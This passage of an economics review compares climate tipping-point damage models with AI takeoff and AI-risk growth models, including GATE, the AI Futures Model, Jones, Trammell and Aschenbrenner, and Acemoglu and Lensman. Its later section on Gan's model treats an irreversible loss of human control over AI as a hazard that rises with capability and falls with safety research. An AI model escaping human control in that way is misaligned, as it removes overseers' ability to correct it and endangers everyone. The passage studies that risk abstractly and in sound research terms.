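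In *Reply to Keen et al* (2022), Dietz, Rising and colleagues answer that the 1.4% is only the additional loss from tipping points, and that the total damage from 6 °C of warming is much larger in their model. They add that most of their results do not include the MERGE curve. Including it raises the effect of tipping points on the SCC only from 24.5% to 26.9%. They also object that the new calibration treats all US environmental spending in the 1990s as a response to climate change.

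The reply is convincing on these points. The curve also averages over simulations that end in 2200, when much of the ice would still be melting and some of the events may not have happened, so Keen and colleagues are wrong to assume that the 1.4% describes a world in which every tipping point has had its full effect.

The criticism of the Atlantic module is stronger, because a model that includes only temperature changes misses harvests that fail for lack of rain. Dietz and colleagues accept the general point. They had already called most of their numbers "probable underestimates", because the literature leaves out some tipping points, some links between them, and some of the ways they do harm. The title of their reply calls the estimates "a probable lower bound". The 24.5% is therefore best read as the cost of the harm that economists had modelled by 2021, which may be much less than the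 full cost.

### How DICE absorbed the result

The most prominent use of the study is in DICE-2023, the latest version of DICE. Its 3.1% loss of output at 3 °C of warming combines 1.6% from a review of damage studies, 1% for tipping points, and a 0.5% allowance for effects that nobody has measured well. In their 2023 working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus cite Dietz and colleagues as the source of the 1%.

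Barrage and Nordhaus added only this number to DICE, not the modules or the fitted curve. They put it on the same quadratic curve as the rest of the damage, so the tipping loss is 0.25% of output at 1.5 °C and 4% at 6 °C. The 4% figure is nearly three times the 1.4% in the original study, although they warn against using their curve above 4 °C.

This treatment gives tipping points considerable weight, adding 1 percentage point to the 2.1% from the other two parts and so raising damage at every temperature by almost half. But it removes the features that distinguish tipping from ordinary damage. It has no hazard and no tail of expensive outcomes. The loss also depends only on the current temperature, like all damage in DICE, whereas a melting ice sheet in META raises sea level over many decades. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their equation omits the effects of prolonged warming on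 sea level or captures them only indirectly.

*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) compares the influence of different modelling choices on 1,823 estimates of the SCC from 147 studies. Three of the four researchers who wrote the 2021 study also worked on it. Tipping points in the damages raise the SCC by about 50%, and so does damage that persists from year to year. Estimates in the top tenth are especially likely to include persistent or growth losses, with an odds ratio of 8.2, compared with 2.1 for climate tipping points. How long a loss lasts can therefore matter more than whether the model includes a tipping point.

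### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 study by Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo is the most direct test of the disputed Atlantic result. The Atlantic circulation carries carbon-rich water from the surface into the deep ocean. As the circulation weakens, the ocean absorbs less carbon dioxide and more stays in the air. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo estimated the size of this effect with a detailed climate model and added it to META.

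By 2100, the circulation weakens by 20% to 50% in the projections they use, and the ocean stores 3.9 to 12.4 billion tons less carbon. For comparison, fossil fuels currently release about 10 billion tons a year. The extra warming is less than 1% of the total, but it causes discounted damage of $3.1 trillion to $8.4 trillion between 2015 and 2200. It raises the SCC by 0.5% to 1.63%, about as much as the cooling of the north lowers it. Adding this missing effect may therefore be enough to turn the Atlantic tipping point from a small benefit into a small cost, even without counting changes in rainfall or storms.

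Their new module also makes the weakening gradual, with the circulation's strength following the temperature from year to year. In the original META, the circulation tips at a random time and temperatures then shift over 35 years. The range of 0.5% to 1.63% covers only gradual weakening, since none of the projections includes a collapse. *Quantifying AMOC Uncertainty in European Climate Damage Projections* (Schaumann, 2026) turns to the cooling itself and sets out a method for calculating how much of the uncertainty about Europe's future losses comes from the Atlantic circulation.

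A much larger estimate comes from outside the SCC literature. According to Common Dreams (2026), the University of Exeter and the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries warned in January 2026 that 2 °C of warming by 2050 could reduce projected world output by 25% once cascading and systemic risks are counted. On META's curve, the loss from tipping points is about 1% even at 3 °C. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 25% covers climate damage of every kind, including crises that spread from one to another.

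In a second report, the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker conclude that climate change brings kinds of risk that existing economic models were never designed to handle, according to *Climate risks far exceed what traditional economic models assume* in Down To Earth. This conclusion supports treating the 2021 estimates as a lower bound, but it doesn't show how far below the true cost they are.

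### Criticism of the concept itself

Some climate researchers think the term "tipping point" does more harm than good. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that it groups together changes with little in common. In popular usage, a tipping point is both abrupt and self-sustaining. Ice sheet loss amplifies itself and is irreversible, but it is not abrupt on a human timescale. Summer Arctic sea ice loss was the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed, but it seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying, and researchers no longer generally regard it as a tipping point. Kopp and colleagues recommend describing each change by whether it is abrupt, whether it is irreversible, and whether it amplifies itself.

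Their most important objection for economic models is to the word "point", which implies a single threshold. In at least some climate models, the Atlantic circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with exactly the same emissions. If a single threshold exists, two worlds with identical emissions would cross it under the same conditions, and better science could in principle find it. A recent review placed the threshold for collapse between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of warming, with low confidence.

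This fits poorly with Lemoine and Traeger's approach, in which the threshold has a fixed location that the planner doesn't know. A yearly hazard like the one in DSICE fits such behaviour better because it treats the timing as random, though a hazard that never fades remains doubtful.

Kopp and colleagues also distinguish outcomes that are known to be unlikely from outcomes whose likelihood nobody knows, and they put many proposed tipping points in the second group. The five-element model's hazard for the Atlantic circulation, 0.063% a year per degree, rests on the opinions of experts who disagreed widely, though it looks like a small, well-measured risk. As an alternative, Kopp and colleagues recommend storylines, which describe how a severe outcome could unfold without giving it a probability. Planners can use a storyline to test whether a sea wall would hold, but a model can't use one to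 compute a social cost of carbon.

The concept is still widely used despite this criticism. The 2025 report by Global Tipping Points, a research collaboration, had 160 authors from 23 countries, and more than 640 scientists endorsed a related declaration.

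## How AI takeoff models treat shocks: GATE and the AI Futures Model

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, applies the design of DICE to automation. The research organisation Epoch AI released it in 2025, with a website where users can change the assumptions and see the effect on world output. As in DICE, a social planner divides output between consumption and investment, and growth has effects that feed back into the economy. Growth in DICE warms the planet, which holds growth back, while growth in GATE pays for better AI, which speeds growth up. Nothing in GATE can suddenly interrupt this process.

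The approach goes back to Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, which divided AI research into many tasks and tied the share AI can do to effective compute. With Davidson's own settings, it predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and newer data bring the prediction forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

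### From investment to automation

GATE has three modules. The AI development module turns investment into effective compute. The automation module uses effective compute to determine the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" that do them. The macroeconomic module combines these digital workers with human workers and capital to produce output, and the planner invests part of that output in more AI.

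The share of automated tasks stays at its starting value until effective compute reaches a threshold. It then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in effective compute until it reaches 100%. If AI could do 20% of tasks at the threshold and full automation required 10,000 times as much effective compute, each tenfold increase would add 20 percentage points. Tasks complement one another, so the ones that still need people limit output.

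*GATE* gives the following laws of motion for hardware, software and effective compute, written here with simpler symbols:

dQ/dt = I·H − δ·Q

dS/dt = θ·S^(1−φ)·R^λ

dC/dt = C·(dS/dt)/S − δ·C + I·H·S

Q is the hardware stock, measured in operations per year. I is yearly spending on new hardware, excluding the extra cost of expanding quickly, and H is how much computing power a dollar buys. The depreciation rate δ is about 30% a year. S is software efficiency and R is spending on software research. The constant θ sets how productive the research is, φ sets how much harder it gets as software improves, and λ sets how quickly extra spending loses its effect.

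Effective compute C is Q multiplied by S, so its equation follows from the other two. Better algorithms make every existing chip more useful, which is why the first term contains the whole of C. Better chip designs raise H, which affects only new purchases. (The equation for C holds as long as the world's computers are far from the limit set by the heat they give off.)

### Steady wear and sudden loss

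In GATE, hardware shrinks only through the term δ·Q, which covers both breakdowns and obsolescence. If the planner stopped buying chips, 74% of the stock would remain after one year and 55% after two, whereas a war could cause losses that large in a day. The size of the largest training run, which determines how capable the best AI is, can only grow, and software has no loss term either.

A one-time loss would enter the model as a sudden drop in the hardware stock, from Q to (1 − ℓ)·Q, where ℓ is the share destroyed. Software efficiency would stay the same, because algorithms survive wherever someone keeps a copy. Effective compute would therefore fall by the same share as the hardware. The trained models would survive too, so AI could still do as many kinds of task as before, but less computing power would be available to run those models and train better ones.

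Software research would continue after such a loss, since in GATE it depends on spending, not chips, although a poorer economy would spend less. The studies that *GATE* cites found that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, software progress alone would make up for the loss of half the world's chips within 9 to 16 months, if new purchases at least replaced worn-out chips. Effective compute would still be half of what it would have been without the loss, which is called a level loss in the terms used for climate damage.

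Rebuilding costs more than the chips themselves, because supply chains can expand only so fast. In GATE, the cost of new hardware is its basic price multiplied by

((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x),

where x is the new hardware bought per year as a share of the existing stock, a sets how soon the extra costs begin, and χ, which is greater than 2, sets how steeply they rise. With an a of 1 and a χ of 3, chosen here for illustration, adding 50% to the stock in a year costs 1.58 times the basic price. If half the stock then disappears, the same order of chips amounts to 100% of what is left and costs 2.33 times the basic price, or 47% more than before.

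That increase makes sense if the disaster also damaged the chip industry, but little sense if it destroyed only data centres, since the factories could produce as many chips as before. If a disaster instead destroys a factory but no data centres, Q doesn't change, so the formula doesn't raise the price even though chips have become scarce. GATE has no separate stock of factories, which take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production.

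Raising the depreciation rate would be a poor substitute for a shock. A 5% yearly chance of losing half the hardware destroys 2.5% of it a year on average, so a modeller could raise δ from 30% to 32.5%. But over five years, there is a 77% chance that no shock happens, and in the remaining cases at least half the hardware disappears at once. The higher rate describes neither outcome. A steeper damage curve in DICE is a poor substitute for random tipping for the same reason.

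*GATE*'s list of limitations includes missing constraints on training data, simplified labour markets and the absence of competition between AI companies, but not wars or supply shocks. Users can imitate regulation by capping the size of training runs or taxing hardware. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* also mentions two gaps. The model leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster, and it overstates growth by treating AI without a body as a perfect substitute for people in every task. Fixing either would change the path of growth but leave it smooth.

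### Learning how far automation can go

In GATE's standard form, the planner knows exactly how much effective compute each further step of automation will take. An optional add-on instead gives the planner a set of possible curves from effective compute to automation. The curves coincide at first, but then one continues to full automation while the others level off at some lower share of tasks. The planner gives each curve a probability, chooses the investments with the best average result, and discards a curve once events contradict it.

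Suppose the curves end at 40%, 70% and 100% of tasks and seem equally likely. Until automation reaches 40%, they all look the same, so the planner learns nothing. Once AI can do more than 40% of tasks, the planner rules out the lowest curve, and the probability of full automation rises from one third to one half. Beyond 70%, full automation is certain.

Learning by survival in Lemoine and Traeger's climate model follows the same rule, but the unknown is where a dangerous threshold lies, rather than how far automation can go, as in GATE. Automating more than 40% of tasks is simply good news. Warming further without tipping is good news too, but under Lemoine and Traeger's uniform prior it also makes the next step riskier. A planner who reaches the limit of automation has wasted some investment but keeps every task already automated, whereas crossing a climate threshold makes the climate permanently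 worse.

The lower curves are also only possibilities that the planner considers. Epoch AI wanted to study the transition to full automation, so the true curve in every simulation is the one that reaches 100%. The planner's doubts can delay investment, but automation never stalls. The add-on models cautious investors, and it would need a different kind of uncertainty to represent an interruption.

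### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model covers less of the economy than GATE but describes AI research in more detail. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes a summary of its equations as of December 2025. The core is

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput,

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort,

effective compute = training compute × S.

As in GATE, S is software efficiency, and β sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and the computing power available for experiments, both with diminishing returns. Doubling the number of parallel coders raises useful coding labour by only about 41%, and halving the computing power for experiments lowers its contribution by 36%.

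As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding, and its research taste improves. Both increase research effort, which improves software and raises effective compute again. If taste improves quickly enough compared with β, each doubling of progress takes less time than the one before, even without more chips or better coding. This happened in 38% of the December 2025 simulations. With the median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving.

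A loss of chips would therefore do more immediate harm to research in the AI Futures Model than in GATE, because it would leave less computing power for training, experiments and running AI coders. The forecasters have already estimated how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute. They use this estimate to work out how much computing power matters in ordinary growth, but it would be just as useful for simulating a shock.

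The AI Futures Model takes its hardware supply from outside the model, as a fixed series of numbers. METR's simplified version, whose series approximates the original's after 2030, shows the general shape. Computing power grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029, and the yearly growth factor then falls gradually from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Neither computing power nor labour ever declines. GATE's planner would respond to a loss by deciding how much to rebuild, but a user of the AI Futures Model would have to enter both the loss and the recovery by hand.

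The same loss would also take longer to recover from later, when growth is slower. If half the chips disappeared while the stock was growing 2.6-fold a year, and growth then resumed at the same pace, the stock would regain its old level in about nine months. At 1.25-fold growth, this would take just over three years.

The newest version, from mid-2026, can estimate when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating any of three trends: the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, or "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

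AI Futures Project finds it somewhat encouraging that the three methods give similar dates. The agreement makes it less likely that the dates result from a badly chosen measure of progress. But all three methods extrapolate from years in which the chip supply kept growing, so their agreement doesn't show that the dates would hold after a shock.

The new version also simulates the leading company's training run explicitly. Better software now takes effect only once a model has been trained with it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. AI Futures Project added this feature while researching Plan A, its proposal for slowing down AI, and can now estimate what would happen if a policy reduced the computing power available for AI development. In principle, the same feature could show the effect of a blockade. AI Futures Project mentions government intervention, but not wars or supply failures,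 as a possible cause of delay.

Forecasters also adjust the model's results by judgement. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved the median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. In the 2026 update, Brendan Halstead lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the probability of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Since that update, AI Futures Project has made all its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so adjustments for "unknown unknowns" do not appear to cover a war.

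### Whether a forecast may leave out wars

Before mid-2026, readers could not tell whether the forecasts allowed for outside delays. AI Futures Project admits that its supplementary material implied they did, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. It now argues that a conditional forecast is more informative than one that tries to weigh the likelihood of various slowdowns.

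This argument is a good one when applied to regulation. Governments deciding whether to slow AI down need to know what would happen if they did not. Barrage and Nordhaus's projection of warming under the policies of 2023 serves the same purpose. A forecast that already allowed for regulation would be harder to use, especially from a group campaigning for it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's call for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret.

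The argument is weaker for wars and supply failures, which most readers can't choose to prevent. Critics of the takeoff forecasts accept that a model may leave such events out, but they complain that readers take the result as an overall prediction, since a date is easier to remember than the condition attached to it. They want forecasters to state the omission clearly and, if the excluded events are reasonably likely, to estimate their probability.

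Their main example is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China might invade or blockade the island for reasons unrelated to AI, and before either government takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously. AI scenarios that include a conflict over Taiwan usually treat it as a result of the AI race instead. When many forecasters expected takeoff in 2027, there was little time for an unrelated conflict to happen first, but later takeoff dates leave more.

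In late 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the probability of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. If the two markets are consistent, these figures imply a hazard of roughly 10% a year in 2028 and 2029. In the spring of 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. At that hazard rate, the shift would have lowered the chance of an invasion before the median date from about 31% to 21%. Shorter timelines therefore weaken the critics' case, but a 21% chance is still too high to ignore.

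An invasion would not necessarily stop AI progress. Chips in data centres elsewhere would keep working, and a war might lead governments to spend far more on AI. The critics call their account of the consequences speculative and ask for better models of them. Their argument that the omission matters is stronger than their argument that its effect is large.

Takeoff forecasters recognise that their trends can break. In its 2025 description of the model, AI Futures Project suggests a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, and accepts that reality is more likely to diverge from the model further into the future. In a simple formula that fits this rule, the probability that a trend of age t lasts another s years is t/(t + s). A six-year-old trend then has a 14% chance of breaking within a year, 33% within three years and 50% within six. This hazard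 falls as the trend gets older, unlike the hazards in DSICE, which rise as the planet warms. The formula covers breaks of every kind, including sudden accelerations.

Converting a conditional forecast into an overall one takes two more numbers, the probability of a disruption and the probability of the outcome if the disruption happens. Halstead's forecast is a 60% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 if nothing slows AI down. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a serious disruption before then, and that it would reduce the probability to 20%. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Both added numbers are guesses, and AI Futures Project has chosen not to make them.

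Omitting shocks also matters more for the later dates in a forecast, because a shock is more likely to have happened by then. Some simulations in the AI Futures Model run into the 2050s and beyond without reaching superintelligence, and it would be unusual for that much time to pass without a major disruption.

### A forecast that multiplied in derailment

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did include such events in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They counted AGI as transformative only if it did nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at or below human cost. They listed ten conditions for this to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had been met.

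| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots become widely available | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
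| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The five technical conditions alone give 1.1%, and the five derailments reduce this by 62%. War, pandemics and depressions alone would reduce it by 40%. Outside shocks therefore matter considerably in this forecast, but the final number is tiny mostly because of the low technical estimates. If the technical conditions were certain, the same derailment risks would leave a 38% chance of success. The technical estimates predate much of the progress that brought the prediction of Davidson's model forward by about a decade.

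Critics accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of the "multiple-stage fallacy", the mistake of dividing an outcome into many steps and giving each a moderate probability, so that the product is bound to be small. Conditional probabilities avoid this in principle, but it is hard to fully imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, if AI could already do most human work cheaply, companies would have an enormous incentive to build more chips and power plants, so 46% looks low for that step.

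The derailment figures also have a problem, because each gives a single probability for the period to 2043 when the risk depends on how long the technical steps take. A 30% chance of war over the twenty years to 2043 is equivalent to about 1.8% a year. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2033, only the first ten years matter, and the chance of war in that time is 16%.

Derailment is also treated as all or nothing, when a war might only cause a delay. Suppose that without a war, AI would arrive between 2030 and 2043, with every date equally likely. A four-year delay would push it past 2043 only if it was due in the last four of those thirteen years, which has a probability of 31%. A 30% chance of such a war would then lower the probability of AI by 2043 by about 9%, rather than 30%, even if the war always came before the AI.

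## Growth models in which AI itself can cause a catastrophe

Economists already use hazard rates in models of AI, but mostly for the risk that AI causes a catastrophe rather than the risk that a shock interrupts its progress. They mainly ask how fast society should develop or adopt a technology that could make it much richer or destroy it. Their answers range from stopping at once to speeding up, largely because their models make different assumptions about what determines the hazard.

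### Jones: faster growth against a constant risk of extinction

In the simplest of these models, from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% for every year that society uses it, but each year of use also carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Society chooses how many years, T, to use AI. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀·e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hT), where g is the growth rate and h is the hazard rate. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

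One more year of use is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Society should therefore stop when

v(c) = g/h,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000, so v is now about 6. With growth of 10% and a hazard of 1%, g/h is 10. Society should use AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

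How much consumption must grow for v to rise from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value v then rises with the logarithm of consumption, so raising it by 4 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It then reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today.

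| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

At a hazard of 2% a year, g/h is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start, whatever the value of γ. Jones calls both hazard rates "completely made up", so the model is more useful for showing how sensitive the answer is to the hazard rate than for choosing a policy.

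A second version replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at the moment of adoption. The economy grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. If γ is 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Even if AI immediately made consumption infinite, the limit would rise only to 7.1%, because well-being has an upper bound. If γ is close to 1, the limit is 35% with 10% growth and 93% with infinite consumption.

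Longer lives affect the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. If AI also halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk for a γ of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Living longer and avoiding extinction are the same kind of benefit, so the falling value of extra consumption does not reduce the gain from living longer. This comparison treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, which would justify more caution.

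Extinction is an absorbing state in both versions, and nobody learns about the risk over time. Society can't reduce the hazard through safety research or by waiting, and Jones lists this among the omissions. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) cites a later paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. A blog post that extends the original model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, allows pauses. Its results initially contained a coding error. In the results from the corrected code of August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

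### Trammell and Aschenbrenner: why faster growth could be safer

In Jones's model, society is safe once it stops using AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a world where dangerous technology already exists, and covers existential risk from technology in general, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as well as AI. In its basic model, the hazard depends on the level of technology, so it continues if progress stops, like the level-dependent hazard in DSICE. If technology stayed forever at any level with a positive hazard, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

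This makes speed valuable. Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage of 50 years, with a hazard of 1% a year, before it is safe. The probability of a catastrophe is 39%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts only 25 years and the probability falls to 22%. If the danger never ends, a catastrophe is certain at either speed, so a temporary acceleration can't make survival less likely.

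The argument needs a reason to expect the danger to end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Their hazard is

h = k·A^α·x^β,

where A is the level of technology, which also sets the highest possible consumption, x is the share of that maximum that people actually consume, and k is a constant. Society gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky production methods or paying for services such as pandemic detection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2. If technology then doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If people instead keep their old level of consumption and devote the whole gain to safety, x halves and the hazard falls by half.

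Early on, people are poor enough that the best policy is to make no sacrifice for safety, so the hazard grows with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less to them and they have a more valuable future to protect, so they give up more and more consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries get richer. The hazard falls fast enough to allow permanent survival only if γ is greater than 1, the same condition that makes Jones's society cautious.

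In the simulation, γ is 1.5, the hazard today is about 0.1% a year, and it starts to fall in about 25 years. With these values, humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. A sudden technological leap equal to ten years of progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would skip ten years of risk. The 65% is not a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see.

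The hopeful result depends on the assumption that β is greater than α. Otherwise, more technology would never let society reduce the hazard without also reducing consumption, and a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version tied risk to consumption, although the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 version, the hazard depends directly on technology, which answers Thorstad's objection but leaves open whether safety measures can keep up.

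The more serious limitation for AI policy is that the argument covers only a balanced acceleration, in which every technology that affects risk arrives sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety tools improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and a world that had a chance of survival becomes certain to suffer a catastrophe. Faster progress in AI could be such a case if safety methods and laws did not speed up with it.

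The argument also weakens if the danger comes from making new discoveries rather than from living with old ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this transition risk by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Without a policy response, doubling the speed has these effects:

| ζ | Hazard per year at each technology level | Time spent at each level | Total hazard |
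|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halved | halved |
| 1 | doubled | halved | unchanged |
| 2 | quadrupled | halved | doubled |

Jones's model corresponds to a ζ of 1, where each advance carries the same risk at any speed, so only stopping reduces the risk. If the best safety policy is already under way, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the simulation's values of β and γ. This high limit assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new diseases does. Some measures don't work this way, such as safety equipment, which has to be bought for every laboratory.

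The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is more careful about speed, concluding that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Some growth is then safer than none, but growing faster than that rate increases the risk.

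### Acemoglu and Lensman: waiting to find out

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is mainly about society learning how dangerous a technology is, which neither of these models allows. It models a milder disaster, in which AI turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, and some sectors of the economy that have adopted it can't switch back.

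In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, so the hazard starts at 0.20 × 5% = 1% a year. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls from 20% to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40, which lowers the hazard to 0.42% and then 0.16% a year. DSICE's planner can't learn from survival in this way.

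The hazard doesn't depend on how many sectors use AI, so slow adoption can't prevent the disaster. It does limit the harm, which Lemoine and Traeger call self-insurance. If the disaster comes, half of the sectors using AI can't stop using it. Each suffers yearly damage of one to five times its output, and the damage grows as the technology improves.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt AI gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm. They assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year and that AI starts out no better. If AI improves by 2.6% a year, by their formula the first sector should switch to AI after about 18 years and the last after 43. At 3.8% a year, the first sector should switch after only 9 years, but the last should switch after 59.

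The wait is longer for a better technology because the damage grows with the technology and never ends. At a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its initial yearly amount. If it grows by 3.8%, the multiple is 500. The result is fragile because it depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate. It also requires the damage to exceed the benefits. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

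Private companies adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector could correct this. A uniform tax could delay adoption but not change its order, so sectors that are profitable for companies and dangerous for everyone else might still adopt AI first. Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors choose freely and bans AI in the most dangerous ones until a set date.

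Their case for waiting assumes that society learns equally fast whether or not it uses AI. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people discover harms, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes both kinds of learning. Waiting is safe but costly. Developing the technology further teaches more than waiting does, but it can't be undone. The paper recommends a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, because this works reasonably well however companies learn.

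### Gan: a takeoff model with a capability-dependent hazard

The economist Li Gan has combined several of these ideas in a takeoff model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a company from the automated coder to an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. With simpler symbols, its hazard is

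h = [a(F) + b(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−K),

where F is the capability of the best model and K is the stock of safety knowledge. The term a(F) is state hazard, the danger of having a model of that capability in the world, which persists for as long as the model does. The other term is step hazard, the danger of moving to a more capable model. It disappears when progress stops, as a threshold-crossing hazard does when warming stops. Safety knowledge reduces both, and each addition of 0.69 to K halves them.

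Gan takes the main inputs from an AI Futures Project example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. Capability rises slowly at first and then very fast, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The monthly hazard rises from about 0.005 to 1.2. At that final rate, a catastrophe would have a 70% chance of happening within a month.

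Whether a pause lowers the total risk therefore depends on its timing. Early on, staying at the current model adds almost no risk, while each month of safety research at the company's usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. From about month 16, a pause with the same amount of research raises the total risk, because the current model is already very dangerous and little of the takeoff remains for the research to make safer.

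Under Gan's preferred policy, the company does only safety research for the first year and then follows its original development path. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it can progress at the original pace with 12.5% of its computing power on capability research, instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety. The aim is to keep the hazard below 4.9% a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year, the time Gan allows before a rival might catch up.

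Whether a policy can meet both limits depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. No policy can guarantee meeting both if productivity might be less than 57% of Gan's central value. The year of safety research is enough if productivity is at least 69% of that value. At exactly 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

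If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe. One set of limits on research computing power stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models exist for longer. A year's pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the company would resume with more computing power and spend less time at the most dangerous levels. That benefit could disappear if ζ exceeds 1, meaning that rushing makes each step more dangerous.

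These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements, as Gan makes clear. Even the 8.3% comes from the project's estimate that strict safety rules, which Gan represents as a one-year pause, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the benefit of pausing is partly an input to the model. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The minimum productivity levels stay the same at these lower risks only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

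### Hazards from AI and hazards to AI

In Gan's model, the supply of computing power keeps growing whatever happens. Neither this model nor the other three include events such as a war that destroys chip factories. All four describe hazards that AI creates for the world, but a takeoff forecast that allows for wars and supply failures needs to include hazards to AI progress.

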